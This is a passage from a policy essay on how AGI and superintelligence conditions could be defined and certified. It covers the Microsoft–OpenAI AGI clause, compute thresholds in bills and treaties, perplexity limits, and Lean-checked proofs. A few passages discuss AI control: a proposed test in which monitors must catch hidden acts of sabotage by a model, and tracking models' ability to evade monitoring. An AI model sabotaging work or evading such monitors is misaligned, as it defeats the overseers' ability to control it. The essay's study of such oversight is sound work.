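An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every job. The 69-year gap is therefore hard to explain as a considered view about technology. Perhaps respondents took "every task" to mean separate pieces of work, while "occupation" made them think of trust, responsibility and the difficulty of combining those pieces. Some may also have been thinking of adoption, although the survey asked about feasibility. The forecasts are now dated, because the survey came out in 2024, before any of the models tested on these benchmarks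 in 2026. But the wording effect is still a reason to specify tasks or occupations when using "human-level at all work" as a condition.

### Whether the market is a good judge

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that economic value is not a mental ability. Self-service checkouts replaced many cashiers without being intelligent, by getting customers to do the work. The law may require a licensed doctor to sign a diagnosis even if an AI is more accurate. Custom also preserves some jobs, since people still pay to watch chess grandmasters whom any laptop could beat. Some abilities, such as comforting a friend, have hardly any market. A condition based on employment could therefore be met because of cheap machines that aren't intelligent, or remain unmet after AGI exists because of a licensing law.

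Defenders of economic definitions reply that people care about AGI largely because of how it would affect work, so it makes sense to measure that directly. This is a good argument for some purposes. If a government wants to increase unemployment benefits when AI displaces a tenth of the workforce, it doesn't matter whether the machines understand anything. The government could base the condition on employment figures and avoid the term "AGI".

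Employment figures arrive too late to serve as a warning about what AI can do, because employers take time to adopt a new technology. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval partly for that reason. Testing ability avoids that delay, but a short task with complete instructions leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. A longer trial could cover more of it. Employers could give an AI a random sample of vacancies for six months, with licensed staff signing whatever the law requires, and compare its work with that of new employees. That would reduce the influence of law and habit on the result and show how much supervision the AI needed.

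### A town of 100 workers

Whether AI can do "most" work depends on how work is counted, even if AI's abilities are fully known. In the Remote Labor Index, half the projects cost $200 or less, and all of them together are worth $143,991. An AI that completed only the cheaper half would have an automation rate of 50% but earn at most 17% of the money.

The same thing can happen across a whole economy. Suppose a town has 100 workers in three occupations. Each job consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and examiners have found which tasks an AI can do better than the workers who do them now.

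| Occupation | Workers | Annual pay | Tasks AI does better, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 30 | $30,000 | 10 |
| Bookkeeper | 40 | $50,000 | 6 |
| Engineer | 30 | $150,000 | 2 |

If "most" means more than half, the AI passes when the examiners count tasks, because it does better at 600 of the 1,000 tasks that make up the town's jobs. It fails when they count wages, because the tasks it does better account for only $3 million (41%) of the $7.4 million the town pays each year. It also fails when they count whole jobs, because it could completely take over only the 30 clerks' jobs.

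These results depend on further choices. Patwardhan and colleagues classified an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were. If the examiners used the same cut-off for automation, the bookkeepers' jobs would count too, and the share of jobs would rise from 30% to 70%. If the scores of 10 and 2 were reversed, so that the AI was good at engineering and bad at clerical work, it would still do better at 60% of tasks and could still take over 30 jobs, but its share of wages would rise to 79%.

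The wage share can also change even if the AI stays the same. If competition from AI halved the clerks' pay, the original 41% would drop to 37%, because the work the AI does best would be worth less. The examiners can avoid this by using wages from a fixed year, much as the 90% threshold uses the jobs of 2025.

Actual employment could differ from all these figures. If employers gave the AI every task it does better and the amount of work stayed the same, the town would need only 40 workers: 16 bookkeepers and 24 engineers. If employers replaced half the clerks and changed nothing else, 85 people would keep their jobs.

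## Who certifies that a condition has been met

Examiners in the town of 100 workers could report a pass or a failure from the same facts, so whoever appointed them would have some control over the verdict. In the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, that control was worth a great deal of money. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI existed, and the companies several times changed how this would be decided.

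### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. The announcement, quoted in Willison's timeline of the AGI clause, made AGI the limit of the deal but gave no test for telling when a system had reached AGI.

By 2023 OpenAI had assigned the decision to its nonprofit parent's board. VentureBeat reported that the board's six directors would determine when the company had "attained AGI", and that such a system would fall outside Microsoft's licence. Their standard came from OpenAI's Charter, which compares AI systems with people at economically valuable work. OpenAI published no rule about evidence, so the directors could have relied on a benchmark, a demonstration or their own impressions. Three of the six (Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) also helped to run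 the company whose claim they would be judging. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. He returned within days, and only one of the six had a seat on the new board. Because the standard was so vague, new directors could have reached a different verdict on the same system.

The $100 billion profit figure that The Information reported in December 2024 came from an unreleased 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. The figure was the maximum total profit to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, not an estimate of what a general intelligence would earn. Under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full. Outsiders never learned who would make the profit forecast or how many years it would cover. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had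 reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Without seeing the contract, outsiders can't tell whether or how the profit figure limited OpenAI's power to decide.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI gave up the final say. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI that the company made. Several terms depended on the outcome:

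- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, as would the exclusive right of its cloud service, Azure, to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

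Microsoft's rights to models and products now ran to 2032 whether or not AGI was declared, and included models developed after AGI. A declaration could still cost Microsoft money, but it could no longer end the company's access to the technology.

The panel's job was to verify declarations, which offered protection against a claim made too early. The published terms gave Microsoft no way to call in the panel if OpenAI built an AGI and did not declare it. Microsoft would seldom have wanted to, since it gained from the delay. Its one reason to do so was that any AGI it developed with OpenAI's technology before a declaration would be subject to limits on computing power.

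The Decoder complained in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* that nobody outside the companies knew who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and his OpenAI counterpart, Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term". In February 2026, a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for applying it had not changed. This confirmed that the contract defined AGI, but the companies still didn't disclose the definition.

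The definition stopped mattering two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment on 27 April. Under the amendment, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Applying these terms requires only dates and financial accounts, with no evidence about AI. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison, The Verge and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, all concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract supports this reading.

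OpenAI did not declare AGI during the six months the panel clause applied, so nobody found out how a panel would have decided. If the clause had still applied when Astra launched, Brockman would have had a contractual reason to say more clearly whether he was declaring AGI.

### Other possible certifiers

A contract panel is one of several options. The table compares six certifiers by what they can examine, what might bias them, and what someone who disagrees with the verdict can do.

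| Certifier | Access | Incentives | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including unreleased models | Has money and reputation at stake | None, unless a contract or law provides one |
| Contract panel | Whatever the contract grants | Depends on who chooses and pays the members | Whatever the contract allows |
| Benchmark organisation | Can test a model on terms the developer accepts | Needs developers' cooperation and sometimes their money | Informal requests for a retest |
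| Forecasting platform | Usually only published evidence | Wants users' trust, but some judges may have bets | Complaints to staff, or a further vote |
| Court | Can order companies to disclose evidence | No direct stake, but depends on the parties' arguments | A higher court |
| Government body | Whatever the law grants | May favour national companies or want more power | Internal review, then the courts |

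The choice of members can determine an expert panel's verdict. A panel of Marcus, Walsh and Goertzel would probably have rejected Astra as AGI, while Agüera y Arcas, Norvig and Chen would probably have accepted it on the same evidence. Marcus and Brundage reduced this problem in their bet by requiring judges acceptable to both, and their stakes are small. A panel with billions of dollars depending on its decision would face more pressure, which would be harder to resist if the contract left "AGI" vague.

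Benchmark organisations are better at producing evidence than at deciding what it means. ARC Prize scored Astra but declined to call it AGI. An outside tester may also be less independent than it looks. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, did not disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score. People who took the benchmark for a fully independent check therefore lacked a fact they needed, although this doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

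Forecasting platforms have to decide whether a condition has been met, often years after it was written. One Metaculus question asks when the first "weakly general" AI will be announced. The system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, answer questions about ambiguous pronouns, explore the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Its training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams. That restriction was reasonable in 2020, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen far more, and developers rarely publish the data needed to check. If the administrators apply the rule literally, they may have to reject a model that easily passes all four tests, but overlooking it would penalise forecasters who took the wording seriously.

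People can dispute whether a condition has been met even when it has no technical content and is much easier to interpret than "AGI". In 2025 traders on Polymarket, where people bet money on future events, staked more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token, who may have bets of their own, settle disputes on Polymarket, and they voted "no".

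In February 2024 Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since started the rival company xAI, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited a paper by Microsoft researchers that reported "sparks" of AGI in the model. He withdrew the suit in June, before any ruling. If it had gone ahead, the court could have ordered OpenAI to disclose internal test results, which a benchmark organisation can't do. But the judge would still have had to choose a definition of AGI, probably after hearing experts paid by each side. Courts are better suited to deciding whether a certifier followed an agreed procedure than to devising the procedure themselves.

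### Definitions in laws and draft treaties

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, defines superintelligence by a system's abilities. The system must be able to operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control. The second requirement is close to ordinary definitions of AGI, so a system that only matched people at most tasks could be a superintelligence under the bill if it also met the other two.

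The Department of Energy, which would run the bill's testing programme, could test autonomy and performance with methods that benchmark designers already use. The third requirement is harder to test because it concerns what a system could potentially do, and a safe test can cover only some of the possibilities. Under the bill, developers must join the programme before deploying any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps by computer chips), whether or not the system meets this definition.

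*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same substitution in a draft treaty. The institute is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The paper defines ASI as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks" and AGI as "systems that perform at human-level across all cognitive domains". Inspectors would not have to apply either definition, because the treaty's limits depend on the size of a training run. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted.

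Anyone planning a training run can estimate in advance where it would fall. A common rule of thumb for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and $D$ is the number of pieces of text it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion pieces of text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban it. An examiner could not test the model's intelligence at that stage, because the model would not yet exist.

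If a treaty took effect only after a system had outperformed humanity or escaped its control, certification would come too late to prevent the harm. This is the main reason to use computing power as the condition instead of an outcome. Computing power also leaves physical evidence, since training a leading model requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Under the draft, governments would locate those chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The United States and China would initially govern the agreement through an Executive Council, and each could verify compliance for itself. They would certify how people used chips, which is far easier to agree on than whether a machine is smarter than humans.

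The substitute measure has two weaknesses. First, it covers models that almost nobody regards as superintelligent, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Second, developers keep learning to do more with the same computing power. If the amount needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, in three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods, although this research is harder to monitor than chips.

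Figures from Anthropic suggest that the Senate bill's threshold is already too high to serve its purpose. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many had taken far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the state of the art, so a law with that threshold could exempt some of the most capable systems in the world.

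The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks those duties address. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the duties, and the developer can later ask it to reconsider. The Act doesn't define AGI, but it provides a working example of a government certifier that uses a numerical threshold and allows exceptions and appeals.

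A stricter law could put the whole burden of proof on the developer. It could treat every new system as a possible AGI unless it belonged to a class that examiners had found incapable, such as models trained only on protein structures. Regulators would then need a convincing test for incapability instead of a test for AGI, and developers would have to put many harmless systems through it.

Using specific abilities as the legal criterion is a compromise between using computing power and using outcomes. A law could apply once a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems, or can do most of the work of an AI research team. Examiners can test for such abilities before harm occurs, without deciding whether the model is generally intelligent. But they need access to the model, and the developer has already trained it by then. If the danger begins during training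 or internal use, a check before public release comes too late.

### Limits on superintelligence without a number

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

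In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That fairly describes what the essay would require of OpenAI today, but it is a little harsh on the proposal, because Altman and Brockman did endorse a measure, which they had not done for AGI in September.

The measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, known as pretraining. For a text of $N$ pieces,

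$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. If it gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options each time. Lower is better. The expression inside the large brackets is the model's pretraining loss, which carries the same information.

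Pachocki (2026) argued for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a week before the essay, and published OpenAI's own figures. In his view, most modern AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a huge amount of text, so progress in prediction is what to track. An employee of METR, a research group that evaluates AI, made a more practical point in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The employee doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on perplexity would capture those gains, which a limit on operations would miss.

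Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and reward. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the comparison Kaplan used, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

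| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower (better) than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher (worse) than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. A limit of 140 on the ability score would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan also objects that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, or could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Kaplan would keep the loss measure but also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

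Perplexity is also a poor measure for a limit defined "relative to people". Language models could predict the next word better than people years ago, when they were plainly worse at most other things, so passing the human score is almost no evidence of superintelligence. The limit would need a second measure with a meaningful human comparison, or it would have to drop the phrase and depend on whether people can keep control.

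The second course is easier to turn into a checkable condition. An independent auditor could keep unpublished text and secret tasks, and every company would have to submit each new model for testing after pretraining and again after reinforcement learning. If the model's loss on the text fell below an agreed number, or its score on the tasks rose above another, the company could not put the model to work until the company's monitors passed a test. The auditor would hide 200 acts of sabotage in a large body of the model's work, and the monitors would have to catch at least 198. Monitors that catch 95% of such acts on average would have about one chance in 400 of passing, while those that catch 99.5% would have a 92% chance.

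The auditor would have to measure loss over the same units of text for every company, because models divide text into pieces differently and their raw losses aren't comparable. It would also have to examine models that companies use only internally. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, and the one from November scored well above the company's best public model, so a check at release would have missed the system closest to any limit.

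The auditor in this example can measure a breach but can't stop one. *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 OpenAI essay by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, suggested an international authority for superintelligence, similar to the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. The essay also called for the public to help set the bounds on AI, but OpenAI conceded that "we don't yet know how to design such a mechanism". Without an international authority, a company that failed the sabotage test could still use its model, and the auditor could only publish the result.

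## Conditions for superintelligence

An auditor who tests a system on secret tasks has to know what a good result looks like. This gets harder as the system becomes better than the people who write the tasks and grade the results.

An answer key is no longer reliable once a system is more accurate than the experts who wrote it. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and get 30 of the answers wrong. A system that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a score of 99% would suggest that a system had seen the key. Human baselines also require people who can do the task. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of moves a system makes with the median for people who completed the same level, but no such figure exists for a problem that nobody has solved.

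Judges can also mistake a better answer for a worse one. In 2016, some professional commentators thought AlphaGo had blundered with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, but AlphaGo won the game. The rules of Go determine the winner, so people could see that AlphaGo had played well without understanding the move, but few tasks outside games have a final score like this.

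Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with a huge group of experts that nobody could assemble, so the evidence for it can only be indirect. They recommend extrapolating AI's abilities through benchmark stitching. If several models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, researchers can use the results to place the two tests on a common scale. That scale ends at the hardest test somebody can mark, and anything beyond it is a forecast. They also want researchers to track how much AI research is done by AI, a "relatively modest measure" that they think could greatly improve forecasts.

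### Proofs that a computer can check

People can judge a system more able than themselves if checking its results is easier than producing them. The clearest case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, $\zeta$, whose zeros control how far the number of primes strays from a smooth estimate. It can be written as

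$$\zeta(s)=0 \ \text{ and } \ s \neq -2,-4,-6,\dots \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

where $s$ is a complex number and $\operatorname{Re}(s)$ is its real part. A small slip in the wording can ruin such a statement. Without the exceptions at −2, −4 and so on, for example, it would be false.

Mathematicians had settled the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, and how to check a proof of it, before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports adding the statement to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any Lean proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the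 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof passed on all four.

| Question | How people checked |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and produced the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that exact statement? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's wording |
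| Could a bug in Lean have let a false step through? | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

A mathematician needs to judge only the wording of the theorem statements, which is a few lines long. Computers can check the other 17 million lines, even if no person could have found the argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files independently and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

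The checks show that the theorem is true, but they don't explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with AI, is 265 pages long and still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The checks also didn't cover what Alpöge wrote about the proof. The announcement mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and critics repeated the number. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), Alpöge admitted three days later that it was a joke.

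In the sciences, predictions can help verify an AI's results, as Lean does in mathematics. *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)* (Thompson, 2024), a list that is still being updated, describes a possible planet that a software engineer with no training in astronomy found using Claude. The engineer published the dates on which the planet should next dim its star, including 19 February 2027. Astronomers can check the prediction with a telescope without following the AI's analysis.

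### What the Riemann proof leaves open

An examiner can't tell from a proof who had the ideas. A machine could have produced the same 17 million lines by working alone for a month or with a mathematician supplying every important step. To judge autonomy, the examiner would need the full exchange between Alpöge and Claude.

Alpöge's own account puts the work somewhere in between. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes choosing to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation for the full problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other things, Claude contributed the length of a chain of constructions at the centre of the argument, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

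Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that the result doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because an AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide it. This assumes that AGI must be autonomous, which only some definitions require. Alpöge's account shows that Claude received guidance, but not that it needed it. Giving the same model the problem without help could test this, but a failed attempt would be hard to interpret unless it was as long and expensive as the original.

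Claude has worked with less guidance on other mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so this was a work of translation. In an earlier project on the zeta function, Anthropic says, Claude found a new result while the person in charge mostly sent messages such as "keep going". These cases are better evidence of autonomy than the Riemann proof, although the results are less impressive.

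The proof is also weak evidence of broad ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most clearly named in advance as a warning sign. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams suggests that AI may instead solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because a proof is much easier to test than a wedding plan. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees that AI research will speed up but observes that superhuman research has come before broad autonomy in the real world.

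Even the claim that Claude did what no person could do lacks a baseline. People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but that doesn't show how long the next attempt would have taken. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, written without AI. Readers using AI soon reported problems in it, and Masullo says it is far from ready. If he can repair it, then one person could have proved the theorem. Shortly before the announcement, Metaculus forecasters expected a proof in about 2035, but that date doesn't provide a baseline either, because it reflects what they expected of mathematics and AI together.

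### Which system made the discovery

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations, starting at rest and driven by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. An unreleased model found the proof as part of a much larger operation, so the result is evidence of what that model, not Astra, can do within such an operation.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 copies of the model working at once and reached the proof 88 hours after the whole effort began. Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups. When the agents solved a related problem, the staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also used Codex to pass the best ideas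 between groups and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. Anyone declaring superintelligence on the basis of this proof would have to specify whether "the system" includes all of that. Outsiders can check the proof, but they can't rerun the discovery without the model and millions of dollars' worth of computing.

OpenAI had also tried the model on all six open Millennium Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The model solved only the Navier-Stokes problem. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." One success in six is extraordinary for problems this hard, but anyone judging the system should also count the five failures.

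The proof may also draw on other people's unpublished work. Willison (2026) explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster said that their drafts had gone into Codex and that OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether it had trained the model on them. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication, and that its proof differs significantly. The company considers it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's sessions helped improve its models.

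This is the same problem as benchmark contamination. A model that has learned from someone's drafts gets credit for steps it didn't discover. Even the rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort, that somebody had solved two Millennium Problems, was a useful hint, because it suggested such problems were within reach. To credit a model with a discovery, an examiner would need to know what it had trained on as well as what it had produced.

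The official Navier-Stokes problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles it. OpenAI proved the two that allow an outside force. Scientific American reported that this solves the problem as written, but that many experts had imagined it without the force and might call the solution a loophole. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) records that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster, again with heavy use of AI, announced a result without the force. Mathematicians had worded this problem with great care, and it still allowed a solution that many of them didn't have in mind. A condition for superintelligence covers far more than one equation, so it is likely to have bigger gaps.

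### Beating teams of experts

A broader condition would require a system to outperform experts in many fields. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, turns this into a numerical rule. The scale runs from simple automation at level 0 to full AGI at level 4, and superintelligence is level 5. For each family of tasks, examiners compare the system with a team of experts who have the same tools and budget, and calculate a margin:

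$$m = \frac{\bar{q}_A - \bar{q}_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{q}_A$ and $\bar{q}_H$ are the average quality scores of the AI and the human team, from 0 to 1, $n$ is the number of tasks, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores across tasks. The denominator is the standard error, which measures how much the average lead is likely to vary by chance. Chojecki suggests a threshold of 2.

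Suppose the AI leads by 0.06 on average and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.10/5 = 0.02, so the margin is 3.0 and the AI passes. With nine tasks, the standard error is about 0.033, so the margin is 1.8. The AI then fails despite having the same lead, because nine tasks are too few to rule out luck.

The rule has the opposite problem when there are many tasks. With 400 tasks and the same standard deviation, a lead of only 0.01 gives a margin of 2.0 and passes. A high margin therefore means examiners can be confident that the system is ahead of people, but not that it is far ahead, as most definitions of superintelligence require. Examiners could fix this by also setting a minimum lead. But if the experts already average 0.95, no system can lead by more than 0.05. Examiners would then need harder tasks, or a scoring rule that gives credit for work better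 than anyone expected.

Chojecki also allows the best automated systems to stand in for the human experts. This would make the test cheaper, but a system could then pass by beating other machines. The system must meet five other requirements to count as superintelligent.

| Area | Requirement for level 5 |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement | The rate of improvement isn't falling in at least 80% of task families, and falls only slightly in the rest |
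| Teamwork and judgement | At least 0.9 for coordinating agents and for giving accurate probabilities; robots also need 0.9 for physical work |
| Cost | At least 0.9 for the amount of good work per dollar |
| Innovation | At least 0.8 on a measure of new tools adopted and successful changes the system makes to itself |
| Overall score | Two fixed steps above its score at level 4 |

The difficulty of reaching the scores of 0.9 depends on the examiners, who choose a baseline that counts as 0 and a target that counts as 1. The target can be the performance of an expert team, so a system could meet the requirement for cost while remaining slightly behind the experts. But Chojecki requires examiners to publish both reference points and keep them fixed while they compare systems.

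Nobody has placed a real system at level 5 by this method, and the paper's own experiments use synthetic data. Chojecki also proves that a level 3 system, or "baby AGI", will reach level 5 with finite resources, assuming that each of its abilities keeps rising at or above some minimum rate until it reaches the threshold. The result follows almost directly from that assumption, and whether real systems improve this way is an empirical question.

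The labels have also changed between papers. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, sixteen days after introducing the scale, Chojecki (2025) described level 4 as AGI but also likened it to "superintelligent" performance, and listed no level 5. A company that reached level 4 could cite whichever paper supported the label it wanted.

### Speeding up AI research

Many people expect superintelligence to come from AI that improves AI. A condition based on the speed of AI research could therefore give an earlier warning than a test of the finished system.

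Chojecki measures self-improvement by a coefficient:

$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

Here $C$ is the system's overall capability score and $R$ is the total cost of the resources it has used, such as computing power and operators' time. If the score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the system uses 10 million dollars of resources, $\kappa$ averages 0.003 per million dollars.

To show that the system caused the improvement, examiners also test a frozen copy. In Chojecki's example, an agent builds itself a new search index and its score rises from 0.78 to 0.84. The frozen copy's score rises to 0.80 over the same period, so the agent gets credit for only 0.04. Examiners then switch off the new index, and the gain should disappear. The procedure is good because an outsider with access to both copies could repeat it.

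Level 5 also requires that improvement not slow down, which is harder to judge because the score can't exceed 1. Suppose the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, for the same spending each time. The second gain is half the first. Chojecki therefore lets examiners convert the score to a scale that stretches the top end, and suggests two. The first measures the fraction of the remaining shortfall that each step removes. Here each step removes half, so progress is steady and the system meets the requirement. The second uses the logarithm of the odds, $C/(1-C)$. The odds triple from 1 to 3 but then grow only by a factor of about 2.3, to 7, so on this scale the same system is slowing down. The examiners have to choose the scale before they see the results.

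The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, defines how much AI speeds up research by comparing progress with and without AI. If a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would have made in a week and a half without it, AI has made its research 50% faster. The group's milestone for automated research is a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

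Every leading company uses AI, so nobody can observe how fast one would progress without it, and estimates of AI's effect vary widely. According to Thompson's summary of METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic, the company's models were improving at about twice the previous rate, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, AI had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Staff estimated that one internal model sped up their own work about 12 times.

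Both figures could be accurate. If coding takes half a researcher's week and AI makes it 12 times faster, the whole week's work takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time. The researcher is then only about 1.85 times as fast overall, because thinking and waiting for experiments take as long as before. A condition based on how fast staff feel they are working would be met much too early.

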